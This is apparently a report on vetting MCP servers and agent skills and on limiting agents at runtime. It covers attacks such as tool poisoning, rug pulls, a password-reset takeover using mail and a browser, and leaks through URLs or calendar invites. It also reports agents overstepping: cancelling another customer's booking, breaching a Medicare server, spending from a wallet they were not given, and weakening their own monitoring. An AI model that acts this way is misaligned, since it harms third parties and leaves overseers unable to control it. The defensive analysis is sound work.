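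Researchers have also audited MCP servers, but mostly for security flaws. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) summarises several earlier studies. One found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers. Another identified 833 vulnerable servers in registries with 67,057 entries. In a third, researchers examined six marketplaces and judged more than half of the listed projects invalid or of little value. None of these figures is a rate of malicious servers, so they aren't comparable with Koi's 11.9%.

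*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested servers running on the internet in July 2026. It found about 640, audited 414 and reported signs of tool poisoning on 47 (11%). These signs don't prove intent to harm, since an honest developer may also write a description that tells the model how to behave. The sample is also small compared with an outside estimate from May of more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses.

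A registry entry can also outlast the project it describes. Many registries only link to a server's code, usually on GitHub, so anyone who gains control of the linked location can replace the code. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) checked the registry mcp.so and found 111 cases where an attacker could take over through the maintainer and 98 where an attacker could do so through a redirected link. Nearly 7% of mcp.so's links to server files didn't work.

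### What the operators check

#### The official MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry, still in preview, is an open list of publicly available servers. It checks that publishers control the name they use, so only the owner of stationbikes.com, for example, could publish a server called "com.stationbikes/hire". Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that the registry stores only information about each server and leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to other marketplaces.

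Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy* (2025) tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they keep servers with security vulnerabilities. They rely partly on users to report problems, and under the policy, removal happens after publication.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a publisher must submit a new version to change an entry, and nobody can alter the old one. This preserves a record of the entry, but not of the server. If Station Bikes runs its server on its own computers, the entry contains only an address, and the company can change the server's code without submitting a new version.

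#### Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories

Anthropic reviews MCP servers, which it calls connectors, before adding them to its directory. It requires every tool to have a title and a label showing whether the tool only reads data or can make destructive changes. Servers that need a sign-in must use OAuth. The directory has both "verified" and "community" connectors, but Anthropic warns, "Verification isn't a security audit." The warning matters because Claude can suggest any connector in the directory during a chat.

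Anthropic also promises ongoing reviews and can remove a connector at any time. A review may reveal a harmful change to a remote server, but the change can reach users before the next review.

To get a plugin through OpenAI's review, a developer first has OpenAI's system scan the server's tools, then sends the connection details and testing instructions. OpenAI allows each server only one published version and one version under review at a time. To change a submission, the developer has to withdraw it and submit it again.

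OpenAI saves an app's list of tools at submission and uses that copy after publication, according to a reply on its developer forum in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. A server therefore can't change its tool descriptions for ChatGPT's users without a new submission, which would stop the "rug pull" that Invariant Labs demonstrated with WhatsApp. But tool calls still go to the developer's live server, and the developer can change its code at any time.

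| | Before listing | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Checks who controls the name | Needs a new entry for new details, but doesn't examine the code |
| ClawHub | Runs automated scans | Scans new versions, but can miss changes to websites that a skill uses |
| Anthropic's directory | Reviews the server and its tools | Carries out ongoing reviews, which may come after the change |
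| OpenAI's directory | Scans the tools and reviews the submission | Reviews new tool descriptions, but the live server's code can change without review |

### What a listing tells a developer

Suppose a developer finds Station Bikes' server in all three MCP directories. The entry in the official registry shows that whoever controls the company's domain published the server, which helps rule out an impostor. The listings from Anthropic and OpenAI show that the server met those companies' requirements when they reviewed it. A clean verdict for a skill on ClawHub shows that the automated review found no serious problem in that version.

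The developer still can't tell from any of these whether Station Bikes keeps a record of customers' journeys or has changed its server's code since the review. The reviewers also didn't know which other tools the agent would have, and the risk of adding the server depends partly on those.

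## How a developer vets an integration

Vetting an integration means checking its origin, code, description, permissions and behaviour, both before and after giving an agent access to it. A marketplace's review covers only part of this, so whoever builds or deploys the agent has to do the rest.

### What two official documents recommend

The NSA's May 2026 guidance on MCP advises organisations to choose actively maintained servers, since many popular ones no longer are. It says organisations that audit code should give MCP servers their strictest review. It also advises them to run servers on their own machines where possible, especially for private data, and to separate tools that handle public information, such as weather data, from those that handle health or financial records. The NSA also recommends a filter that allows outgoing connections only to listed addresses, a sandbox for each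 tool, and an inventory of every tool with its version and known problems.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is general guidance on agents that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the NSA. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Third-party tools should come from trusted sources and be up to date. Agents should be able to use only approved versions of approved tools, and someone should check those versions regularly.

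The advice in both documents is based on expert judgement, and neither document tests how much that advice reduces harm. Neither describes a single integration from first inspection to later review, but their recommendations can be combined into one procedure.

### The procedure in order

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the publisher and that someone maintains the project | Impostors and abandoned software |
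| 2. Read the code, or the contract if the code runs elsewhere | Functions missing from the description |
| 3. Read every tool description as the model will see it | Hidden instructions and biased wording |
| 4. List each permission and remove what the task doesn't need | Access that makes a mistake or attack worse |
| 5. Trace where data can go | Leaks through the server or through other tools |
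| 6. Test in a sandbox with hostile inputs | Harmful behaviour that nobody noticed in reading |
| 7. Fix the version | Silent updates |
| 8. Record the approval | Approvals that nobody can trace or withdraw |
| 9. Review again on any change | Old approvals of something that is now different |

#### Reading before running

A developer who wants to add Station Bikes' MCP server can start at the company's website, which should link to the server. The project should also have recent releases and a contact for security reports. Servers can disappear quickly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of remote MCP servers still valid fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

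The code matters because a malicious tool can have an honest-looking description. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested this with 16 tools, half of which were malicious versions of real tools with their descriptions unchanged. A set of written rules judged only half the tools correctly from their descriptions, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 81% with a record of the files, programs and network connections each tool used, and to 88% with the tool's observed effects in a mock environment. Adding an analysis of the source code lowered accuracy to 81% again, because the rules rejected two honest tools after the analysis revealed powerful functions in them. With so few tools, each one changes the result by six percentage points, but descriptions are clearly weak evidence.

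If Station Bikes runs the server itself, the developer can't read the code, so the contract or terms of service should state what data the company keeps, who else receives it and whether customers get notice of changes. The company could still break these promises, but the developer would have them in writing.

In the third step, the developer requests the raw tool list and reads all of it, including the descriptions of individual inputs, because an approval dialog may show only part of it. The main danger is hidden instructions, but wording that praises a tool is also a problem because models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. If "find_bikes" is described as the best choice for every journey, an agent may offer the traveller a bicycle when she needs a taxi. The directorate's guidance recommends a standard format for descriptions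 that avoids such language.

#### Permissions and data

The fourth step applies least privilege. The six agencies give two examples of access that is too broad: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not just those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

The developer traces what data each tool receives, where the server sends it and which other tools could pass on the result. For example, "find_bikes" takes a station code and a date, which reveal little. If it also had an optional "notes" field, the model could put anything from its context window there, including another customer's phone number. The developer can remove the field or limit what it accepts.

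#### Testing

A developer tests an integration in a sandbox that contains fake files and passwords and has no access to real ones. The developer gives the agent ordinary tasks, then puts hostile instructions wherever an outsider could write text, such as a product description or an error message.

An honest tool may also open files and contact other computers, so the developer needs a way to tell which of these actions are suspicious. *SkillSentry* (2026) checks whether an effect disappears when the skill is switched off, and whether the advertised task requires that effect. If a skill that converts PDF files causes a connection to an unknown server that the conversion doesn't need, the developer has good reason to reject the skill.

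A sandbox run with no malicious actions is weaker evidence than one with them, because a malicious tool might wait for a certain date or for a file that the sandbox doesn't contain. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, limited each run to five minutes and warn that seeing no malicious action doesn't show that a skill is safe.

#### After approval

To keep the version from changing, the developer installs one exact release and turns off automatic updates. Storing a hash of the code and tool descriptions also helps. A hash is a short value calculated from a text, and it changes if the text does.

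Watching version numbers works poorly for remote servers. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly made the same calls to tools on 16 servers and compared the replies. From day 22 onwards, the replies of seven tools had changed, although every server still had its original version number. A changed reply may be harmless, but a developer who watched only version numbers would have missed all seven. Comparing replies isn't fully reliable either. In a simulated attack, a rule based on this comparison reduced corrupted results from 6.3% of calls to 1.7%, but it would have refused only three of the seven tools that changed in the real test.

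Registries don't fill this gap. *Same Name, Different Server* examines one that keeps versions of a server's general description, package names and addresses, but not of its tool definitions.

Integrations need frequent review because their tools change. In the latest versions of the servers studied for *MCPEvol-Bench*, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that saving time by rechecking only the servers that have changed before misses too many changes in the others. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text that the reviewer read, and also checking every server at regular intervals.

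### How a permission approved once becomes dangerous

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an invented scenario in which an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents start relying on the agent's output.

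An attacker then takes control of a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow. Through that tool, the attacker can use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The payments set off no alerts, and they look normal in the logs because a trusted agent made them. The agencies describe this as a confused deputy problem.

Least privilege would have limited the damage, since an agent that writes to suppliers doesn't need permission to rewrite contracts. A later review could also have helped, but only if someone had known to hold one. The agent's permissions stayed the same while other agents came to depend on it more and one of its tools came under new control. A rule that calls for review only when a tool asks for new permissions would have missed the problem. A new agent that relies on the output, a new type of data or a new owner of a connected tool should also trigger a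 review.

### Adding mail to an agent with a browser and a calendar

The traveller's employer gives its staff an agent with a browser and a calendar. The employer now wants to add a mail integration so the agent can find booking confirmations, enter trips in the calendar and draft replies to hotels. The integration offers seven permissions.

| Permission | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages | Allow in a separate travel mailbox | The agent needs bookings, not the rest of the traveller's mail |
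| Read attachments | Allow in the same mailbox | Tickets often arrive as PDF files |
| Create drafts | Allow | The traveller can correct a draft |
| Send messages | Refuse | She can press "send" herself |
| Delete messages | Refuse | The task never requires it |
| Change settings | Refuse | One forwarding rule could copy all her future mail to a stranger |
| Read contacts | Refuse | The hotel's address is already in its message |

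The agent has a separate mailbox because letting it read the traveller's main one would be risky when it also has a browser. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password through a link sent by email. A hostile web page could tell the agent to request a reset on a shopping site, find the link in the traveller's mail, open it and choose a new password. The agent could take over any account that relies on her email address for password resets in the same way. The attack needs both tools, so a reviewer who examined only the mail integration might allow it to read the main mailbox, since it couldn't send, delete or change anything there.

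Although the reviewer refused to let the agent send email, it can still send text out through its other integrations. It can use the browser to leak a message's text through a web address, as Rehberger demonstrated in 2023, or use the calendar to invite an outside guest to an event with that text in its description. If the browser is signed in to the traveller's webmail, the agent can also use every function that the reviewer refused there.

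The employer therefore has to change the two older integrations as well. It limits the browser to a list of travel sites and keeps it signed out of webmail. It also stops the agent from inviting people outside the company. A mail rule copies only messages from known travel companies to the new mailbox, so password resets from other sites never reach the agent.

Some risk remains. An attacker could send a false booking confirmation that gets past the mail rule, and the agent might then enter the wrong departure time. The sandbox test should include such a message, along with one that contains hidden instructions. The approval could look like this, with invented details:

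```
integration:    travel mail, version 2.3.1
task:           find bookings, enter trips, draft replies
allowed:        read and draft, in the travel mailbox only
refused:        send, delete, settings, contacts
approved with:  browser (12 travel sites, signed out of webmail)
                calendar (no outside guests)
descriptions:   hash 9f3c71...
review:         on any change to the above, or by 1 March 2027
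approved by:    R. Shah
```

The "approved with" entry limits the approval to this set of tools. If the employer later adds a payment tool, someone has to review the whole set again.

### Ten integrations make 45 pairs

An agent with *n* integrations has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of integrations, so ten make 45 pairs and an eleventh adds ten more. Approving ten integrations separately checks none of these pairs, nor any of the 120 possible groups of three. The groups of three matter because private data, hostile text and a way to send data out may each come from a different tool.

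*Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes the argument formally. If a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it is safe too, because the combination can do everything each skill can do alone. But safe skills can form an unsafe combination, because together they may have abilities that none of them has alone. A reviewer who examines the skills one at a time can't observe those abilities. The result follows almost directly from the definitions and doesn't show how often dangerous combinations occur.

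*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) searched a collection of 1,520 skills for pairs that seem safe individually but could be risky together. The 651 skills that passed an individual check formed 211,575 pairs. A person spending a minute on each pair would need about 3,500 hours, so the pairs have to be checked automatically. The automatic check flags a pair if the two skills together match a forbidden pattern, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Both abilities were common in the full collection, where 45.6% of skills could read files and 70.5% could send data. A flagged pair has the abilities needed for a leak, but it may never cause one.

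Ravindran and Deochake give an example with two legitimate tools, one that reads a database and one that updates projects on GitHub. Their system approves each tool separately but stops an agent from reading database records and then updating GitHub, because the records could end up there. With all its rules, the system handled all 20 test scenarios correctly. A simpler version without the rules about combinations handled all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step ones. The researchers designed the scenarios along with the rules, so the results show that the rules work as intended, but not how well they would work elsewhere.

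For each of ten integrations, a developer can record whether it reads private data, whether it brings in text from outsiders, and whether it can send data out. This is quicker than reviewing all 45 pairs by hand, and a simple program can then find every set of integrations that together have all three properties. The program would flag mail and a browser as a risky pair, but someone would still have to think of the password reset. According to *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), proving that secure components stay secure when combined is an open problem.

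### How well scanners detect bad tools

A scanner can miss a malicious tool or flag a harmless one. *MalSkillBench* tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills from ClawHub that it treated as harmless. The table shows six of the 12 configurations.

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Honest skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 1.6% | 23.4% |
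| Cisco, with a language model | 7.3% | 36.6% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 13.4% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 71.3% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 78.4% | 0.1% |

No scanner did well on both measures. VirusTotal's result also depends heavily on the sample. The team had generated about four fifths of the malicious skills itself, and when it counted only those that attackers had published, VirusTotal moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. Its low rate of false alarms is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the legitimate skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal.

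Results for the same scanner vary widely between studies. Truong-Le and colleagues tested Cisco's scanner without a language model, and it caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 10 of 65 malicious skills and flagged none of the 13 harmless ones. Part of the difference is probably that Truong-Le and colleagues counted any single alert as a detection. A developer who reads that a scanner "catches 91%" needs to know how many harmless tools it flagged and which skills it was tested on.

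Unfamiliar skills are particularly hard to vet. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise malicious skills from their wording and tested it on collections it had never seen. It caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. The ready-made scanners that raised few false alarms caught only a small fraction of the malicious skills.

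Scanners also miss many malicious tools for MCP servers. *MalTool* (2026) generated 100 tools for each of 13 kinds of harm. Cisco's MCP scanner missed 5% of the tools that sent data to a remote server but 97% of those that collected passwords or keys. A combination of several scanners missed only 8% of the tools that collected passwords or keys, but 76% of those that encrypted a user's files. VirusTotal missed all 1,300 tools.

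*VIPER-MCP* (2026), a study of security flaws in servers, helps explain false positives and false negatives in scanning. Part of Cisco's scanner assessed tools by their descriptions, so it flagged legitimate tools with powerful functions and missed flaws in the code of tools with harmless descriptions.

Running a skill in a sandbox makes it much easier to tell whether it is malicious. Truong-Le and colleagues found that a language model judging skills from their contents alone caught 54 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 of 60 legitimate ones. With a record of what happened in the sandbox, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. Adding the findings of fixed rules raised the number caught to 68, with no more false alarms. In one test, *SkillSentry* caught 96.1% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4.2% of legitimate ones. Other scanners that relied on a model's judgement wrongly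 flagged 43% to 54%. Both teams were testing their own systems, and attackers haven't yet had much time to adapt to them.

These results support using scanners to reject obvious malware and to decide what a person should examine first. A clean result is weak evidence that a tool is safe, especially if the scanner never ran the tool.

### Whether checking every integration is too slow

If a person has to study every service before an agent can use it, plug-ins and MCP seem to lose much of their advantage. Reviewing every skill also looks impractical. According to *MalSkillBench*, one marketplace lists over 1.6 million skills, and daily submissions to major platforms have passed 500. At an hour per skill, reviewing 500 submissions a day would take more than 60 full-time reviewers.

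An organisation, however, has to review only the tools its own agents use. If a custom integration takes ten working days to write and a plug-in takes one day to vet, the plug-in still saves nine days. The main drawback of vetting is that an agent can no longer find an unknown tool in the middle of a job and use it at once. The NSA advises caution about this kind of discovery unless the organisation can verify where a tool comes from or check its authorisation. This restriction seems reasonable for an agent with access to mail or money.

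One way an organisation can reduce the work is to keep a list of approved tools, so that any team can use a tool on it without vetting it again. The list leaves out unusual tools that only one team needs, and if approval takes months, people may connect those tools without asking. It also doesn't cover combinations of tools unless it states which ones may be used together.

Developers can also match the review to the risk. A public timetable may need ten minutes and a payment tool several days. *SkillScreen* (2026) automates part of this by scoring the text of each skill and sending those with high scores to a person, though it doesn't look for attacks that exist only in the attached code. The time this saves depends on the number of false alarms. Among 200 legitimate skills, a scanner that flags 23.4% would send about 47 to a reviewer, while one that flags 4.2% would send about eight. In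 the procurement scenario, however, the attacker got in through a tool that everyone considered low-risk. The level of review should therefore depend on what the agent can do with all its tools, not only on what the new tool does.

Organisations can also share reviews. If 40 companies want the same server, one careful review could replace 40 hurried ones. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending MCP with a registry that admits only verified participants, which would help especially with identity. But a shared reviewer doesn't know each company's data or other tools, and a single mistake affects everyone who relied on the review. Reviewers may also receive too many submissions to handle, since generating a malicious tool with a commercial model cost one to three cents on average in the tests for *MalTool*.

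All three methods save the most time on the early steps of the procedure. Each organisation still has to decide on permissions, trace its own data and check the combination.

### Who is responsible for each check

Tool publishers, agent developers and the organisations that deploy agents can each assume that someone else has done the checking, as several makers of agent software did when Dynatrace's researchers reported their attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance divides its advice among the developers, vendors and operators of agents, but has no separate list for companies that only publish tools. Each party can do things that the others can't.

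| | Tool publisher | Agent developer | Deploying organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Describes tools accurately and offers narrow permissions | Shows the full descriptions and lets users switch off single tools | Chooses the tools, the data and the permissions |
| Combinations | States what each tool reads and where it sends data | Keeps servers' tools distinct and supports rules about combinations | Decides which tools may work together |
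| Changes | Gives each change a new version number and announces it | Detects changed descriptions and asks for approval again | Repeats the review and withdraws approval if necessary |

A publisher's choices can make later steps easy or impossible. If Station Bikes puts searching and booking into one tool, the employer can't allow one without the other. Only the publisher knows when the code on a remote server has changed. But a dishonest publisher will neglect these duties on purpose, so the other two can't rely on its word.

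The agent's developer decides what everyone else can see and control. An organisation can't compare tool descriptions if the agent hides them, and it can't keep a tool at a fixed version if the agent always installs the latest one. The developer usually doesn't know which tools customers will add later, so it can't approve their combinations in advance.

Only the deploying organisation knows the task, the data and the full set of tools. It should also name the person who accepts the risk, and the six agencies recommend that its policies define who is legally accountable for an agent. A private user such as the traveller makes the same decisions without a security team. She can't audit code or run hostile tests, but she can connect fewer accounts, refuse permission to send and delete, and keep the agent out of the mailbox that receives her password resets.

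## Permissions, approvals and logs while the agent runs

Vetting can show that a tool does what its description says, but not that an agent will use it sensibly. A booking tool with clean code and an accurate description will still cancel the wrong booking if an agent requests it. In several incidents from 2026, agents trying to complete assigned tasks went beyond what they were allowed to do, with no reported prompt injection or malicious tool. To prevent this, a developer has to limit what the agent can do while it runs.

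### A pilates class, a Medicare portal and a cryptocurrency wallet

Andrew Bird, of Melbourne, used OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to manage his email and calendar and book restaurants. In April 2026 he asked it to get him into a pilates class that was often full. According to *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates* (Tidy, 2026), the agent manipulated the gym's system to book classes months ahead, against the gym's rules. Bird then wondered whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class. The agent tried cancelling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, and the gym's system accepted the cancellation, which moved Bird from fourth place to third.

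Bird found out because the agent told him. It explained that the gym's API didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. He asked it to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't, so he had it write a security report for the gym's owners.

Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, writes that Bird never asked the agent to remove anyone. But he had asked about moving up the waiting list, which happens only when somebody ahead leaves it. In a notice about the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) uses "specification gaming" for shortcuts that achieve an objective but conflict with what the user intended. Most of the public account comes from Bird, who has since deleted his blog post about the incident.

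The second incident involved an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It had internet access and was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to describe the events of 19 June. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run commands on the server of a Medicare statistics website without an account or password. It read some of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or personal information.

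Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of earlier runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the team emailed the agency that runs Medicare at its address for public tip-offs. Agency staff found the message the next afternoon. The agency could fix the flaw and delete the test file, but that could not reverse any access that had already happened.

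By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another agent changed an organisation's internal systems while looking up public data.

In a test on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. The wallet's details were public. The model's written reasoning questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September. Confirmed cryptocurrency payments generally can't be cancelled, so only the recipient could have returned the money. OpenAI has also reported that some agents weakened their own monitoring.

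We can't tell from these cases how often agents overstep. Several happened in training or testing, where agents may have fewer safeguards than a customer's agent would. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, because its reporting framework is voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The delays are more informative, since in the Medicare and cryptocurrency cases a company with its own security team took weeks or months to learn what its agents had done.

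### What people approve

In its default mode, AutoGPT showed the user each command and waited for a reply. Typing "y" approved the command, "y -5" approved the next five, and "n" ended the program. The user could also type a comment for the model, as the user did in the weather run. Continuous mode removed this approval step, and the program displayed a warning that it might run forever or do things its user wouldn't normally authorise.

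AutoGPT showed the same approval prompt for a web search as for a file deletion. A user who typed "y -5" to approve five commands in a row, expecting searches, could therefore approve a deletion that the model hadn't yet proposed.

Current agents offer finer approval settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can require approval for each command, edit files freely but require approval for other commands, or only read files and propose a plan. It can also run without the user's approval, as in its "auto" mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions instead.

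Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of the requests they see. Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful reader would approve those too, so the figure doesn't prove that users approve without reading. To measure carelessness, researchers would have to add some harmful requests and count how many users approved them.

Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. Watching may be a sensible way to supervise an agent on screen, but it doesn't work for a Dot that books hotels while its user is asleep.

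### Whether agents should ask less often

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that people who get too many confirmation requests become habituated and stop paying attention to them. They cite earlier research for this and didn't test it themselves, but simple arithmetic is also a reason to ask less often.

Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls during a job, and one of them would do serious harm. If the user has to approve every call, reading the requests at ten seconds each would take her 33 minutes. She is more likely to glance at them, and might catch the harmful one 20% of the time. If the harness requests approval for only the five calls that seem most dangerous, she can spend a minute on each and might catch a harmful one 90% of the time. If those five include the harmful call 80% of the time, her overall chance of stopping it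 is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. With these invented figures, reviewing five calls gives her a better chance of stopping the harmful one than reviewing all 200, as long as the five include it more than 22% of the time.

Real jobs may contain few calls that need such attention. In the same study of autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it examined were irreversible. The six agencies' guidance recommends human approval where a mistake would be serious, such as before an agent deletes critical records or sends data out of the network. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

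The main objection is that somebody has to predict which calls are dangerous. Users routinely cancel their own reservations, so a harness that sorts calls by type might have let the gym agent proceed. The hospital case involved only a download, which is easy to mistake for a safe call because it only reads data. Agents that operate a screen are even harder to supervise this way, because the harness may register both a harmless choice and a payment as a click.

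Letting another model decide also leads to errors. Anthropic tested the reviewing model in auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had overstepped, and the reviewing model missed 17%, or about nine. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In the hospital case, OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data.

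Asking for approval less often is probably still better, as long as fixed rules handle the calls nobody sees. The wording of each request also matters. A user may approve "Cancel reservation 1043?" without thinking, but "Cancel another customer's reservation?" would make most people stop.

### Limits that work without a person watching

#### Credentials that expire

An agent with a permanent password can use it at any time, and so can anyone who steals it. A short-lived credential works like this:

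1. The harness requests a token for one purpose, such as reading the travel mailbox.
2. An authorization server checks that the task permits this and issues a token that expires after ten minutes.
3. The harness attaches the token to the tool call.
4. When the job ends, the server cancels any tokens that are still valid.

The service also has to check permission on every request. The agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical customer-support agent whose system checks permissions only at the start and then reuses the result. When an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, the agent can still manage customers' accounts because the system doesn't check its permissions again.

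Credential expiry limits how long an agent or a thief can misuse access, but a harmful call takes less than a second, and the Medicare agent didn't need a credential.

#### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent's programs can reach, regardless of the model's output. The harness starts each command in a separate environment that contains only the files for the job. A filter blocks every outgoing connection to an address that isn't on a permitted list. When this happens, the agent receives an error and can try another approach within the same limits.

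A sandbox can also reduce the number of approvals, because the user doesn't have to review commands that can't affect anything outside it. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84% in internal use.

Limits on an agent's network access have to cover every way it can reach outside systems. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent whose terminal, where it runs code, has limited network access. The agent also had a web browser and connections to services such as Google Drive, and the limit on the terminal doesn't affect those.

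After its incidents, OpenAI stopped models from reaching the live internet during training and evaluation. That is a strong measure for a laboratory, but an agent that books trains needs access to the railway's website.

#### Rules checked on each call

A program outside the model can also examine each tool call before it runs. Doshi and colleagues describe an agent that resolves calendar clashes. Its user books an appointment at a sexual health clinic, and the agent offers to move a work meeting. It then emails her coworkers about the change and includes the reason. No attacker is involved, and both tools work correctly.

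Doshi and colleagues propose four types of rule for such an agent:

- Some actions are forbidden, such as putting private details in an email to people who weren't invited to the event.
- Some are compulsory, such as telling everyone invited when a meeting moves.
- Some can go ahead without confirmation, such as the first message to each person about the change.
- The user has to confirm the uncertain ones, such as an email that may need to mention something private.

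A simple rule could forbid the agent from sending email after it has read the calendar. This would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer tell people about changed meetings. Hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email would keep the agent more useful.

The team checked its rules in a mathematical model of the agent. Without the rules, the checking software quickly found sequences of calls that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none among the sequences it searched, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. The team hasn't yet built a working version. The method depends on correct labels for private data and for what each tool can do. MCP's labels are optional hints, so the team would have to change the protocol to make them compulsory.

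*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that a developer can add to an existing agent with about ten lines of code. The agent's software then sends the details of each tool call to a separate server, which allows the call, refuses it or holds it for review. The server can apply fixed rules, consult a language model or ask a person. Its rules can refer to the agent's identity, the tool's inputs, the destination address and earlier calls in the session. For example, an administrator could let an agent send email only until it has read the payroll file. Luo and colleagues don't report how many attacks AgentGuard stops or how many legitimate calls it refuses, so its value in practice is unknown.

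ToolGuardian, the system that Ravindran and Deochake tested on 20 scenarios, also checks each call while the agent runs, comparing it with a profile of the current task. Network access may be fine for a weather query, but not after the agent has read sensitive files. The researchers built the checks in three ways: as logical rules, as risk scores with thresholds, and as instructions to a language model. All three judged every scenario correctly, including the legitimate ones, so the test doesn't show which is best. But logical rules give the same answer each time, and a reviewer can find out which rule caused a refusal.

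#### A plan that outside text can't change

All these checks come after the model has chosen an action. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that prevents outside text from determining that choice.

Suppose the traveller asks her agent to read the hotels' replies, record the group rates in her spreadsheet and tell her which is cheapest. One reply contains hidden instructions to send the guests' phone numbers. In an ordinary agent, the reply enters the context window of the model that decides what to do next. CaMeL uses two models. The first sees the traveller's request and the list of tools, but never the contents of the replies. It writes the whole plan as a short program, which might look like this:

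```
replies = read_mail("hotel replies")
rates   = extract(replies, "hotel name and nightly rate")
write_rows(spreadsheet, rates)
show_user(cheapest(rates))
```

An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the plan line by line. At the second line, it passes the replies to the second model, which returns names and prices in a fixed format. This model has no tools. The hidden instructions may still influence it, but they can't add a line to the plan that sends phone numbers.

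Outside text can still supply a dangerous input to a fixed plan. If the traveller asks the agent to send the guest list to the address in the cheapest hotel's reply, an attacker could put a false address in that reply. The interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it applies a policy, such as not sending personal data to an address taken from an email unless the user agrees.

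The team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks that includes prompt injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%. The loss was much smaller than in Maloyan and Namiot's test of strict isolation between servers, although the tasks and models differed.

"Provable" means the guarantee follows from the design and doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. The guarantee covers only what the policies cover, and someone must write those policies. A hotel can still lie about its price, and the second model will report the lie. CaMeL also works poorly for some requests. If the traveller asks her agent to do whatever the hotel needs to confirm the booking, the first model can't plan the steps without knowing what the hotel wrote.

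CaMeL wouldn't have stopped the gym agent either, because no outside text misled the agent. The model that wrote the plan could have included the cancellation. The table compares how the four kinds of limit might have worked in three of the incidents.

| Limit | Gym booking | Medicare portal | Cryptocurrency payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring credentials | Little help, because the agent acted during the job | No help, because it needed no password | No help, because the wallet's details were public |
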